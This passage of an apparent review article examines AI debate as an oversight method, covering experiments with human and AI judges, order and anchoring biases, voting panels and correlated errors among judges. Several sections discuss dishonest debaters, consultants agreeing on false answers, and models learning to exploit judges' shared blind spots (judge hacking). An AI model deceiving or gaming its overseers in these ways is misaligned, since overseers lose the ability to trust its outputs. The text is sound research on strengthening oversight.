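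Kartik and colleagues also show how a second debater can make the first reveal less. Suppose revealing evidence takes effort or money, and a debater is deciding whether to mention a mildly helpful fact. If the debater stays silent, the judge will think worse of the case than the debater does. But an informed opponent tends to move the judge's belief toward the truth, even while arguing for the other side. The debater can therefore expect the opponent's evidence to correct some of the misjudgment, and so gains less by revealing the fact. In some cases the judge ends up worse off with two opposed parties than with one. A strict limit on the length of a debate could have a similar effect, since every minor fact takes up space that could go to a better one.

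The effect reverses when parties stand to lose something by hiding evidence, for example because an auditor may discover it and impose a penalty. Each party then reveals more when it faces an informed opponent. Irving and colleagues suggest a related rule, under which the judge punishes misleading behavior that the other debater exposes. A developer could also record every document and test result a debater has seen and check afterward for anything the debater left out.

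### Judges who couldn't read the passage

The main early tests of judged debate with text used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The debaters could read the passage, but the judge saw only the parts they quoted.

In a 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues, which used human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, which used language models as debaters, language-model judges were right 76% of the time after a debate and 48% with neither the source passage nor a debate. Human judges were right 88% and 60% of the time under the same two conditions.

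These experiments nearly meet Milgrom and Roberts's conditions. Both debaters had read the same passage, they wanted opposite verdicts, and the judge could trust that the quotations were genuine. The relevant evidence came out, which is encouraging but not very surprising under these conditions. Earlier experiments on the same questions had been less successful. According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), debate often failed to improve on simple baselines until researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

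Hiding the passage also makes the judge's ignorance artificial, because a person supervising an advanced AI system may have all the relevant documents and still not understand them. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that debaters had helped partly by finding evidence rather than by helping the judge evaluate it.

In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues extended the tests to mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images, with weaker models judging stronger ones. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate's gains over consultancy were smaller in these tests than in the hidden-passage experiments. Jiang and colleagues add that without an information gap, debate could do worse than asking the judge to answer directly.

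The choice of comparison also affects how good debate looks. If a consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time and the judge always believes the consultant, the judge will be right only half the time. Debate can beat that accuracy without bringing out much evidence. A fairer comparison lets the consultant argue for the answer it believes is correct.

### When the judge can see the whole problem

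Elasky and colleagues used this fairer comparison. A stronger model wrote a solution and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the debates, a second copy of the stronger model acted as critic and could agree or disagree with the solution. The judge saw the full problem and the solution in both conditions. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, so the researchers could check every verdict against a known answer.

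The score averages the judge's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The percentages below are how often each model solved the problems alone.

| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 points |
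| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 points |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 points |
| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 points |

The first pair's gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt but remained statistically significant. The small changes for gpt-oss and for Qwen3.5-35B with Qwen3-4B could be due to chance.

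Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was about as good at this as the judge, so the judge had little to learn even from careful checking. Debate did not need a large gap in problem-solving ability to be useful, since the Qwen pair that gained 14 points had the smallest gap of all five pairs.

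In the successful pairs, critics mainly stopped judges from approving incorrect solutions. The share they approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected hardly changed. A critic could point to an input on which a program gave the wrong output, or to an example in a puzzle that the proposed rule didn't fit. The judge already had all the information needed to find these errors, so the critic directed the judge's attention rather than supplying a missing fact.

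Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first response to the solution. Debates without rebuttals would cost less, but the result doesn't support the idea that a long exchange allows a weak judge to settle much harder questions. This may have been a poor test of that idea, since a single counterexample is enough to refute a program. Elasky and colleagues also didn't train the models to debate, and rebuttals could matter more in training.

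Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the two conditions for success always held or failed together, so the experiment can't show whether one would be enough. Still, a developer can test for both before using debate to supervise a model, by giving the critic and the judge problems with known answers, comparing their accuracy and checking whether the judge verifies what the critic says.

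### Letting the debaters agree

Jiang and colleagues question whether the participants should be opponents. A debater who can't concede has to keep defending an answer even after hearing a good reason to abandon it, and the judge then has to choose between two sophisticated arguments. Their alternative, called disagreement resolution, borrows from human mediation. Two AI consultants start with different answers. In each round they identify the point their disagreement depends on, called the crux, and then each either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or run out of rounds, and the judge reads the exchange and gives a final answer.

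On three sets of expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. The largest gain in any condition was 27.5 percentage points.

A simplified version of their mathematical model shows where the improvement can come from. Suppose exactly one consultant starts with the right answer, and a judge who has to choose between the two picks it with probability q. With standard debate, the judge's accuracy is q. With disagreement resolution, let R be the share of cases in which the consultants agree on the right answer and W the share in which they agree on the wrong one. If the judge accepts whatever they agree on, accuracy is:

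R + q(1 − R − W)

This accuracy is higher than q whenever R / (R + W) > q, which means the consultants must be right more often when they agree than the judge is when choosing between two answers. For a weak judge with q = 0.55, accuracy rises to 66.5% if the consultants agree on the right answer half the time (R = 0.5) and on the wrong one 20% of the time (W = 0.2). It falls to 51.5% if each happens 35% of the time.

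The method shifts much of the work from the judge to the consultants, which makes sense if the consultants are more capable and trying to find the truth, as Jiang and colleagues assume. They say that debate and disagreement resolution are similarly vulnerable if a model is fundamentally dishonest, but the argument for debate gives some reason to doubt this. A dishonest debater faces an opponent who gains by exposing it, whereas two dishonest consultants could agree on the same false answer, leaving nobody with a reason to tell the judge what was wrong with it.

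Even honest consultants may agree too early, as agents in multi-agent discussion often do. Jiang and colleagues' results are a good reason not to force models to defend answers they have come to reject, but the results don't show that supervisors can do without an opponent. Elasky and colleagues' design kept a critic without forcing disagreement, because the critic was free to agree with the solution.

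### The judge's place in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 Marie Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketched one in which debate training helps make an AI system honest. As Elasky and colleagues summarize it, the argument works only if debate provides a trustworthy reward, training converges and explores enough possible behavior, and debaters can't win with arguments too obscure for the judge to evaluate.

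The judge's verdicts determine that reward, so the case assumes that the people whose judgments go into training judge well. They don't have to be perfect, because if they pick the wrong winner in 10% of debates at random, an honest debater still wins 90% of the time on every kind of question, and training still favors honesty.

Now suppose judges are wrong in 10% of debates because they always misunderstand one kind of question, such as how currencies are rounded. The overall error rate is the same, but on those questions the dishonest answer wins every time, and training teaches the model to give it. A debater might also learn to steer other arguments toward currency rounding, so that the error affects more than 10% of debates. Collecting more judgments from people with the same misunderstanding wouldn't reveal the problem. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 debate proposal, discussed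 this kind of systematic human error in a 2025 post.

The disclosure argument can't rule out such errors, because it assumes that a judge who has all the facts will decide correctly. In the 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues asked whether any argument would persuade a judge who starts out believing a false statement. They suggested training judges, giving more weight to those who prove reliable, taking a majority vote of several, and identifying the questions that people can't judge with confidence. Each remedy would need testing on questions where the researchers know the answer and the judges are likely to be wrong for the same reason.

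## Whether the first speaker or the first score sways the judge

Everyone who reads a debate transcript sees the arguments in the same order. If that order affects their verdicts, many judges will make the same mistake without hearing from one another. Judges who learn of an earlier verdict may also follow it instead of checking it.

### Four detective stories

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one debate about a detective puzzle. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The judges had not read the story and earned a small bonus for choosing the right side. In one puzzle, a diamond necklace disappears during a party. The first debater accuses a guest whose pointed heels could have marked the bedroom carpet, and the second accuses a colonel with unusually large pockets.

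The debaters alternated, each speaking three times. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In some of the debates, the researchers had slanted one side's arguments, which moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points on average. Without those debates, the figures were 75% and 32%.

The differences between speaking first and second are large, but they come from only four stories. The true side always opened in two of them, and the false side always opened in the other two. Comparing the two orders therefore also means comparing different stories, and the pair in which the true side opened may have been easier to judge. Even if order had no effect, there would be a one in six chance that the two easiest stories were that pair, and recruiting more judges would not reduce that chance.

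Liu and colleagues' data provide two rough checks on difficulty. Readers of the puzzle website that the stories come from vote on whether each suspect is guilty or innocent, and six AI models also judged the unmanipulated debates.

| Story | True side spoke | People who were right | AI judges who were right | Website votes calling the culprit guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing quarterback | First | 72% | 3 of 6 | 82% |
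| Diamond necklace | First | 66% | 2 of 6 | 58% |
| Stolen trophy | Second | 51% | 5 of 6 | 88% |
| Missing briefcase | Second | 29% | 3 of 6 | 66% |

The third column covers the 242 people whose written explanations the researchers analyzed, and it includes slanted debates.

The puzzles in which the true side opened don't appear to have been easier, since the website's readers and the AI judges both did slightly better on the other two. Difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but it could explain some of it. The readers had the full story, whereas the judges saw only the facts that the debaters presented, and a puzzle that is easy in full can be hard in a debate. In the necklace case, people who relied on physical evidence such as the heel marks were right 29 times out of 34, while the others were right 4 times out of 16, so a verdict can evidently depend on which clue the judge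 focuses on. Running every story in both orders would separate the effect of order from the effect of the story.

### AI judges and the last word

Research on AI judges suggests the opposite, that the second speaker has an advantage. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four language models debate 145 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, before a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each pair of models held 290 debates in which the debaters took turns. In five of the six pairings, the second debater won significantly more than half of these debates.

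One likely reason is that the second debater has more chances to reply. When each side speaks three times, the second debater can answer all three of the first debater's speeches, but the first can't answer the second's closing speech.

The design allows another explanation, though. The first debater chose which side to argue, and the second had to argue the other. Before choosing, the first debater read a description of a judge whose opinions conflicted with its own, and the models often chose the side that this imaginary judge would like. The real judge was not told to hold those opinions. On average, it picked the same side in 86% of the debates about a given question, whichever models were arguing. If it tended to share the debaters' original opinions, the first debater often chose the side that was less likely to win. Carro and colleagues repeated each debate with the other model opening,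 but that model also chose its side, so the repetition would not remove the problem.

The questions also had no correct answers, so the experiment can show that speaking second helps a debater win, but not how many wrong verdicts this causes.

The second speaker had less of an advantage in the detective debates. Both sides opened with facts selected in advance and wrote their accusations independently. Their rebuttals answered a prepared statement of the opponent's case instead of the opponent's words, so the second debater had the last word but learned nothing from going second. This might explain why the debates did not favor the second speaker, but people and AI judges also seem to read debates differently. In the four unmanipulated debates, people chose the first speaker 71% of the time, while the six AI judges did so in 9 of their 24 verdicts. Both groups read the same transcripts, so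 the difficulty of the puzzles can't explain the difference. Four debates are too few to show that the difference would hold elsewhere.

### Simultaneous turns and swapped order

Having both debaters write at the same time removes the advantage of hearing the opponent first. In each round, they see only the speeches from earlier rounds. Carro and colleagues used this format in their 2026 experiments with human and AI judges, citing the second-speaker advantage. However, the format leaves both final speeches unanswered. It also suits some kinds of debate poorly, since a critic can't criticize a solution that doesn't exist yet.

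The judge still has to read one of the two speeches first. The 2026 experiments therefore also used a version of each transcript with the speeches in every round swapped. This works only if the debaters wrote simultaneously. In a debate with alternating turns, swapping would place a reply before the argument it answers, so the researchers would have to run a new debate with the other side opening.

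A small calculation shows what swapping achieves. Suppose that the arguments alone would lead a judge to favor the right answer by 3 to 2, but the judge doubles the odds for whichever side comes first. The odds for the right answer are then 3 to 1 when it comes first and 3 to 4 when it comes second. If the judge reports only verdicts, the two readings produce one vote for each side, and the tie hides the judge's preference for the right answer. If the judge reports odds, multiplying them and taking the square root removes the effect of order:

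√(3/1 × 3/4) = 3/2

Swapping positions can't remove a bias that favors the same debater in both. Suppose the wrong side wrote more, and the judge also doubles the odds for the side with the longer argument. The same calculation then gives odds of 3 to 4 for the right answer, so the judge picks the wrong one.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured both problems with AI judges that compared pairs of written answers, without a debate. Models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judged every pair in both orders. Swapping the order reversed the verdict in 55% of cases. A judge that tossed a coin would reverse only half of its verdicts, so the judges must have been responding to position. They preferred the answer shown first 78% of the time. After the researchers averaged the two orders, judges still gave answers from their own model family about 7 percentage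 points more support than other judges gave the same answers. That bias shouldn't favor either side when both debaters are copies of one model, but a preference for longer arguments could.

Order can strongly affect individual verdicts without changing a judge's average accuracy. If a judge who would be right 70% of the time without bias favors the first position, accuracy might rise to 80% when the right answer comes first and fall to 60% when it comes second. The average across the two orders is still 70%. This may be why *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that showing the answers in both orders had little effect on accuracy. Order could still have changed individual verdicts in that study. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) did find a bias toward certain positions in its debates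 about hidden passages. The bias was similar in people and GPT-4-Turbo and much stronger in the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo.

An AI judge can read a debate in both orders without remembering the first reading. A person can't, so researchers need different people for each order, and the bias cancels only across the group. If everyone reads the same order, adding judges can make the result less accurate. In the detective debates where the true side spoke second, accuracy was 32%. If order alone caused that, the majority of three independent judges would be right only 24% of the time.

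### When the judge sees an earlier score

The judges in all these experiments worked alone, so the order of the speeches could sway them but another judge's verdict could not. The two influences need separate remedies: swapping the speeches to counter the effect of their order, and hiding earlier votes to keep them from swaying later judges.

*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) separates the two kinds of influence by giving a model earlier cases and varying their facts and recorded outcomes independently. The facts produced a contrast effect, as when an ordinary application looks worse after an excellent one. The recorded outcomes had the opposite effect and moved the new decision toward those outcomes.

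The situation closest to a cascade is one in which a judge sees an earlier score for the very item it is judging. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested this with eight language models and 20 texts, including summaries, stories and reviews of computer code. The models scored each text from 0 to 5, and a score of at least 4 counted as acceptance. There were three conditions:

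- The judge saw only the task, the text and the scoring guide.
- The judge also learned that the text was a revision.
- The judge learned that it was a revision, which attempt it was, and what score it had supposedly received before.

The earlier score was a random number below 4, and the text was the same in all three conditions. Seven of the eight models gave lower average scores in the third condition than in the first. The table shows four of the eight models. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

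| Model | Change in average score | Cohen's d | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −0.44 | −22 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.67 | −14 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.71 | −3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.02 | +4 points (could be chance) |

The third condition added the attempt number along with the score, so the score may not account for the whole change. Two closer tests with GPT-4.1 had different results. On one piece of creative writing, its average score fell from 5.00 to 4.36, and whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9 made little difference. On one summary, each additional point in the earlier score raised the new one by about 0.27.

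Lowering a score in this situation isn't obviously irrational. Nothing available to the models showed that the earlier score was random, and a low score from a competent judge is a reason to look for faults. But the score supposedly described a previous draft, and the judge could read the current text. It is rational to follow the early players in an information cascade because they have private evidence, whereas the earlier judge would have had none about the current text, only an opinion of similar material. A system that averages the two scores counts the first one twice, once directly and once through its influence on the second.

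Kapetanovic and colleagues also measured the effect of wrong verdicts, using 441 human-labeled cases from a company that checks whether messaging campaigns follow its rules. An older classifier had mislabeled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it judged the cases from scratch, 23.0% when told only that the case was a revision, and 11.3% when it saw the classifier's wrong label. For the 219 cases that the classifier had labeled correctly, the researchers invented a wrong earlier label. Seeing this label lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. GPT-4.1 switched to the invented label in 17 of the 167 cases it had judged correctly without it.

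Every earlier label in these tests was wrong, so the tests measure the harm of following bad verdicts but not the benefit of following good ones. Whether a second judge should see the first verdict depends partly on how often the first judge is right. But if the second judge's job is to catch the first one's mistakes, showing it the first verdict is counterproductive because that halves the number of corrections.

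Telling the model to disregard earlier evaluations helped in one test and failed in another. With this instruction, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 219 cases was 74.4% whether or not it saw a wrong label. On the summary, the earlier score still lowered its rating by 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the instruction. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the drop to 0.63. Kapetanovic and colleagues consider removing irrelevant earlier scores the most direct safeguard.

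Removing the score may come too late if it has already influenced which evidence the judge receives. *Who Makes the Decision?* (Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines a system that looks for crime in Bitcoin transactions. One program gives a transaction a risk score, an AI investigator gathers evidence, and an AI judge gives a verdict. When the evidence consisted of anonymous numerical features, the judge followed whatever risk score the researchers inserted. When the facts were explicit, stronger models decided correctly. Across the song and trading experiments, models likewise relied more on the crowd when they had little usable evidence of their own.

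Hiding the score from the judge did not make the verdict an independent check, because the investigator had seen the score while gathering the evidence. An independent check would require someone to gather the evidence again without knowing the score.

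## Panels of judges who vote or deliberate after an AI debate

Judges who don't see each other's verdicts can't copy them, but they also can't use them to catch mistakes. Carro and colleagues compared judges who voted privately after an AI debate with judges who talked first. They analyzed answers from 507 people, some of whom judged alone, and more than 75,000 decisions by AI judges.

### Planted beliefs and second answers

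The debates concerned ten scientific and technological developments that many people know little about. For each one, the researchers wrote a true and a false general claim, and ten pairs of specific statements, with one statement in each pair fitting each claim. In one pair about supersonic aircraft, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that the government paid for exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable. People who believe the false general claim, that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft, are likely to choose the false statement.

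Each person first said which general claim they believed, then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Next they read a debate in which two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each wrote three speeches of up to 100 words, and they answered again. People in the deliberation conditions then talked in a chat room and answered a third time.

About half of the people began by believing the false general claim. AI judges already knew most of the facts, so the researchers planted a belief in each one by instructing it to hold a particular general claim. Before the debate, 87% of the AI judges' specific answers matched the planted belief. Half of the planted beliefs were false, so average accuracy started near 50% by design. That starting accuracy is a poor measure of how good AI judges are, and only the changes from it are informative.

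Debate raised the accuracy of people judging alone from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who questioned a single AI consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

### What voting and talking added for people

| People | Before the debate | After the debate | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judges | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
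| Majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Confidence-weighted vote of three | 45.8% | 65.3% | |
| Deliberation among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Deliberation with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Only the gains in the first three rows were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues created the voting panels afterward by assembling 72 groups of three people from the other conditions who had read the same debate, and counted their private answers as votes.

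The groups gained 19 percentage points from the debate, while their individual members gained 13. Most of this difference is arithmetic, because a majority vote magnifies its members' tendency to be right or wrong. If each judge's accuracy rises from 45% to 58%, the accuracy of a majority vote among three independent judges rises from 43% to 62%, almost exactly what the experiment found.

A fairer way to assess the vote is to compare groups with individuals after the debate. The groups were right 62.5% of the time, while individuals in the three conditions that supplied their members were right 58.6% of the time. This difference of about four percentage points is too small to establish with 72 groups. Voting also requires three people per verdict, and *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists limited attention and throughput among the main bottlenecks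 in human supervision of AI.

Weighting the votes by confidence raised the number of groups that got the right answer only from 45 to 47. Weighting is still reasonable for people, because their confidence was somewhat informative. Those who reported confidence of at least 75 after the debate were right 74% of the time.

The people who deliberated met in groups of two to four for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Of the 127 participants, six switched from the wrong answer to the right one and seven switched from right to wrong, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Anyone relying on that confidence would have trusted the panel more after the discussion, even though its answers had not improved.

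Discussion appears to have helped less here than in the Buenos Aires experiment, where short discussions in small groups made a crowd more accurate. Much of that benefit came from averaging several groups, which Carro and colleagues did not do. Their participants also had less to tell one another, because everyone in a room had just read the same 600 words or so and no judge held a fact from the debate that the others lacked. The experiment therefore tests whether judges sway one another, not whether deliberation would recover unshared evidence. Participants also answered privately before talking, which helps other human groups and may be why the discussion did no harm.

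In the last condition, each person entered a chat room with two AI models that had opposite planted beliefs. The participants didn't know what they were talking to. Their small improvement during the discussion could be due to chance.

### AI panels and their majorities

Carro and colleagues built most of their AI panels from three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. They gave a majority of one (2 to 1 or 4 to 3) the true belief in half of the panels and the false belief in the rest. In deliberating panels, the judges wrote their key points, replied to one another and then gave final verdicts. They all wrote at the same time in each round rather than in sequence, so this design can't show whether an information cascade would form.

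| AI panel | Before the debate | After the debate | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | |
| Three copies, confidence-weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% | |
| Three copies, free to disagree | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Three copies, consensus required | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Seven copies, free to disagree | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Seven judges from different models, free to disagree | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

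The figures for panels that were free to disagree are averages over individual judges, and the others are for group decisions.

Requiring consensus lowered accuracy the most, almost entirely in panels where the majority held the true belief. Their accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%, while panels with a false majority stayed at about 8%. However, the researchers counted a panel as wrong if it failed to agree, which happened in about 16 of 386 panels. The number of correct panels fell by 19, so deadlock could explain most of the loss. A developer who sent deadlocked cases to another judge might lose much less accuracy than the table shows.

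Judges in the minority changed their answer during deliberation much more often than judges in the majority. When three copies were free to disagree, 25% of minority judges and 8% of majority judges changed. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%. Some of these judges might have changed their answer without any discussion, as many of the GPT-4o agents tested by Hao and colleagues did when they reconsidered alone. Carro and colleagues didn't have judges reconsider alone for comparison. They also didn't ask for a private verdict after the discussion, so their results don't show how many judges still disagreed with the answer they gave.

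Among three copies that were free to disagree, deliberation lowered the accuracy of judges with the true belief from 97% to 85% and raised that of judges with the false belief from 4% to 15%. These changes cancelled out in the averages because the researchers had created equal numbers of true and false majorities. Real panels don't have this balance, so following the majority will help on average if most members start out right and hurt if a question misleads most of them.

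When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 deliberated, minority judges with the true belief abandoned the right answer 16.5% of the time, while those with the false belief adopted it only 8.6% of the time. Deliberation would be more useful if correct judges were the harder ones to sway. Carro and colleagues suggest that incorrect positions may be more persuasive when all the judges are alike, which would count against the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The evidence for this is weak, since the same pattern in three-judge panels could be due to chance. The instruction that planted the beliefs also complicates the result, because it told judges to answer from an assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons, and a model may follow one half of that instruction more faithfully than the other.

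### Why the mixed panels improved

For the mixed-model panels, the researchers drew each judge at random from five models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In these panels, minority judges gave way more often when they were wrong than when they were right. In panels of seven, 27.8% of mistaken minority judges adopted the right answer, while 11.1% of correct ones abandoned it. Average accuracy rose by six points during deliberation, but fell by about three among seven copies of one model.

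This is the most encouraging result for AI panels, but diversity may not fully explain it. The researchers also gave each judge in the mixed panels a persona with a religion, political affiliation and other traits, so the benefit could come from the models, the personas or both. The planted false beliefs also took hold less well in these panels. Even where the design called for a false majority, 53% of the judges' answers were right after the debate. Judges who simply joined the larger side would often have moved toward the truth, and a false belief that a model holds weakly is easier to give up. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in mixed panels, and it might have produced the same benefit with less computation.

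Panel size made no reliable difference, but the design would have hidden most of the benefit of a larger panel. Going from three judges to seven added two judges who held the true belief and two who held the false one, so the new votes largely cancelled out.

AI judges' confidence was also a worse guide to correctness than people's, because it depended more on the planted belief than on whether the answer was right. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random from judges with the same planted belief, the right answer came with more confidence 83 to 89% of the time if the belief was true, but only 10 to 37% of the time if it was false. AISI's research agenda includes the question of whether developers should give more weight to confident raters or to raters whose confidence has proved accurate. Testing whether AI judges' confidence is accurate would require questions on which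 they hold a false belief, since those are the questions where weighting by confidence could do harm.

The questions are another limitation. The researchers wrote the statements without having experts check them, and at least one that they count as true is debatable: that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs. The questions also test knowledge of facts more than the ability to follow a long argument, an ability that a supervisor of advanced AI would often need.

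### Nine judges worth two votes

Seven copies of one model provide fewer than seven independent opinions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much independence a panel gains when its members come from different developers. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it.

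The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimated that a panel of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 91% of the time.

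Batra and colleagues used a formula from survey statistics to count how many independent voters three agents were worth. It works for a panel of any size. Suppose the judges' errors all have variance v, and any two judges' errors have correlation r. The average of n judges then has variance:

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent judges has variance v/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent judges the panel is worth:

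m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Kohli found an average correlation (r) of 0.391 between judges' errors, so a panel of nine is equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/r, or about 2.6. The table compares this panel with one whose errors are less correlated.

| Judges | Effective votes if r = 0.1 | Effective votes if r = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
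| 9 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| 25 | 7.4 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| Unlimited | 10.0 | 2.6 |

Three judges with a correlation of 0.1 are almost as useful as an unlimited number with a correlation of 0.39, so a developer gains more from finding a judge who makes different mistakes than from adding many similar ones.

The formula is exact for averages but only approximate for majority votes. Some of the shared errors may also be disagreements about language. Kohli chose many sentence pairs on which people were divided, and nine models might share a defensible reading that most of the 100 people didn't choose. But the panel also had only about two effective votes on RewardBench, a test in which judges pick the better of two answers. Human annotators scored higher on the sentence tasks, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes by the same measure.

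Kohli tried giving more weight to accurate judges and using a statistical model of each judge's habits. Even with access to the right answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the panel and independent judges. If all nine judges make the same mistake, no set of weights can produce the correct verdict.

Asking one model several times is even worse. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) repeatedly asked individual models which of two answers was better. The correlation between errors in the same model's verdicts was 0.94 to 0.97 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for models from the Chinese developer MiniMax. At a correlation of 0.95, even an unlimited number of verdicts is worth only 1.05 independent votes. Going from one verdict to five raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels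 that mixed model families also did worse than independent judges would have.

### Why private votes can still be wrong together

The judges in both studies voted privately, so private voting alone does not make their errors independent. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that shared weights, data and training processes may make AI systems' outputs more correlated than people's.

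The order of the speeches is another shared cause of error. When Carro and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 3 4B no planted belief, it was right 68% of the time when the true side's argument came first and 27% when that argument came second. As in the detective debates, a majority vote among judges who all read the false side first would be even less accurate than a single judge.

Rhetorical tricks can have the same effect. Liu and colleagues slanted arguments in those debates with jargon, extra length, fallacies or a repeated early claim. If a trick lowers each judge's accuracy from 54% to 45%, it lowers the accuracy of a majority vote by three independent judges from 56% to 43%.

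### Juries with different blind spots

An AI system can learn to exploit weaknesses that judges share, which researchers call judge hacking. In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that juries could reduce this danger. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of the argument, a jury helps only if its members don't all make the same systematic errors.

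An invented example shows how much diversity could be worth. Suppose each of three judges always misunderstands one topic in ten. If they misunderstand the same topics, the majority is wrong on 10% of topics, just like a single judge. If their blind spots are unrelated, at least two judges share one on this fraction of topics:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The majority is then wrong on 2.8% of topics. With seven judges, it is wrong on about 0.3%. If no two judges share a blind spot, the majority is never wrong.

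These percentages describe topics chosen at random, but a debater could learn to steer arguments toward the 2.8% of topics. Diversity makes such topics rarer and harder to find but may not eliminate them. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't test this danger, because their debaters had to defend assigned statements and couldn't look for the judges' weak points.

Another approach is to change the debate so that an honest argument can survive some mistakes by the judges. Geoffrey Irving's 2025 post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, describes a debate in which Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob may overrule the human judges' answers to at most a small, fixed share of all questions. Alice can win only if her argument holds up whichever answers Bob overrules. She would lose if her claim rested on one doubtful judgment, but might win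 if it had several separate lines of support.

It is hard to say which questions the share refers to. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally face, but trained debaters might ask them very unusual questions, most of which could fall within that 1%. A comment on the post raises the opposite worry, that Alice could hardly ever win. Any single subject is a tiny part of all possible questions, so Bob might be able to overrule every judgment that bears on her claim.

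The practical problem for juries is finding judges whose errors differ. Kohli's and Yang's results show that choosing models from different companies is not enough. Mixing people with AI models may work better. Carro and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Axel Abels and Tom Lenaerts in which mixed groups of 2 to 16 members outperformed groups of only people or only language models. The people were individually less accurate, but their errors were more varied. Carro's own chat rooms, each with one person and two AI models, don't settle whether this would work after a debate. The two models had opposite planted beliefs and agreed only about a third of the time, so in most rooms a majority vote would have matched the person's answer.
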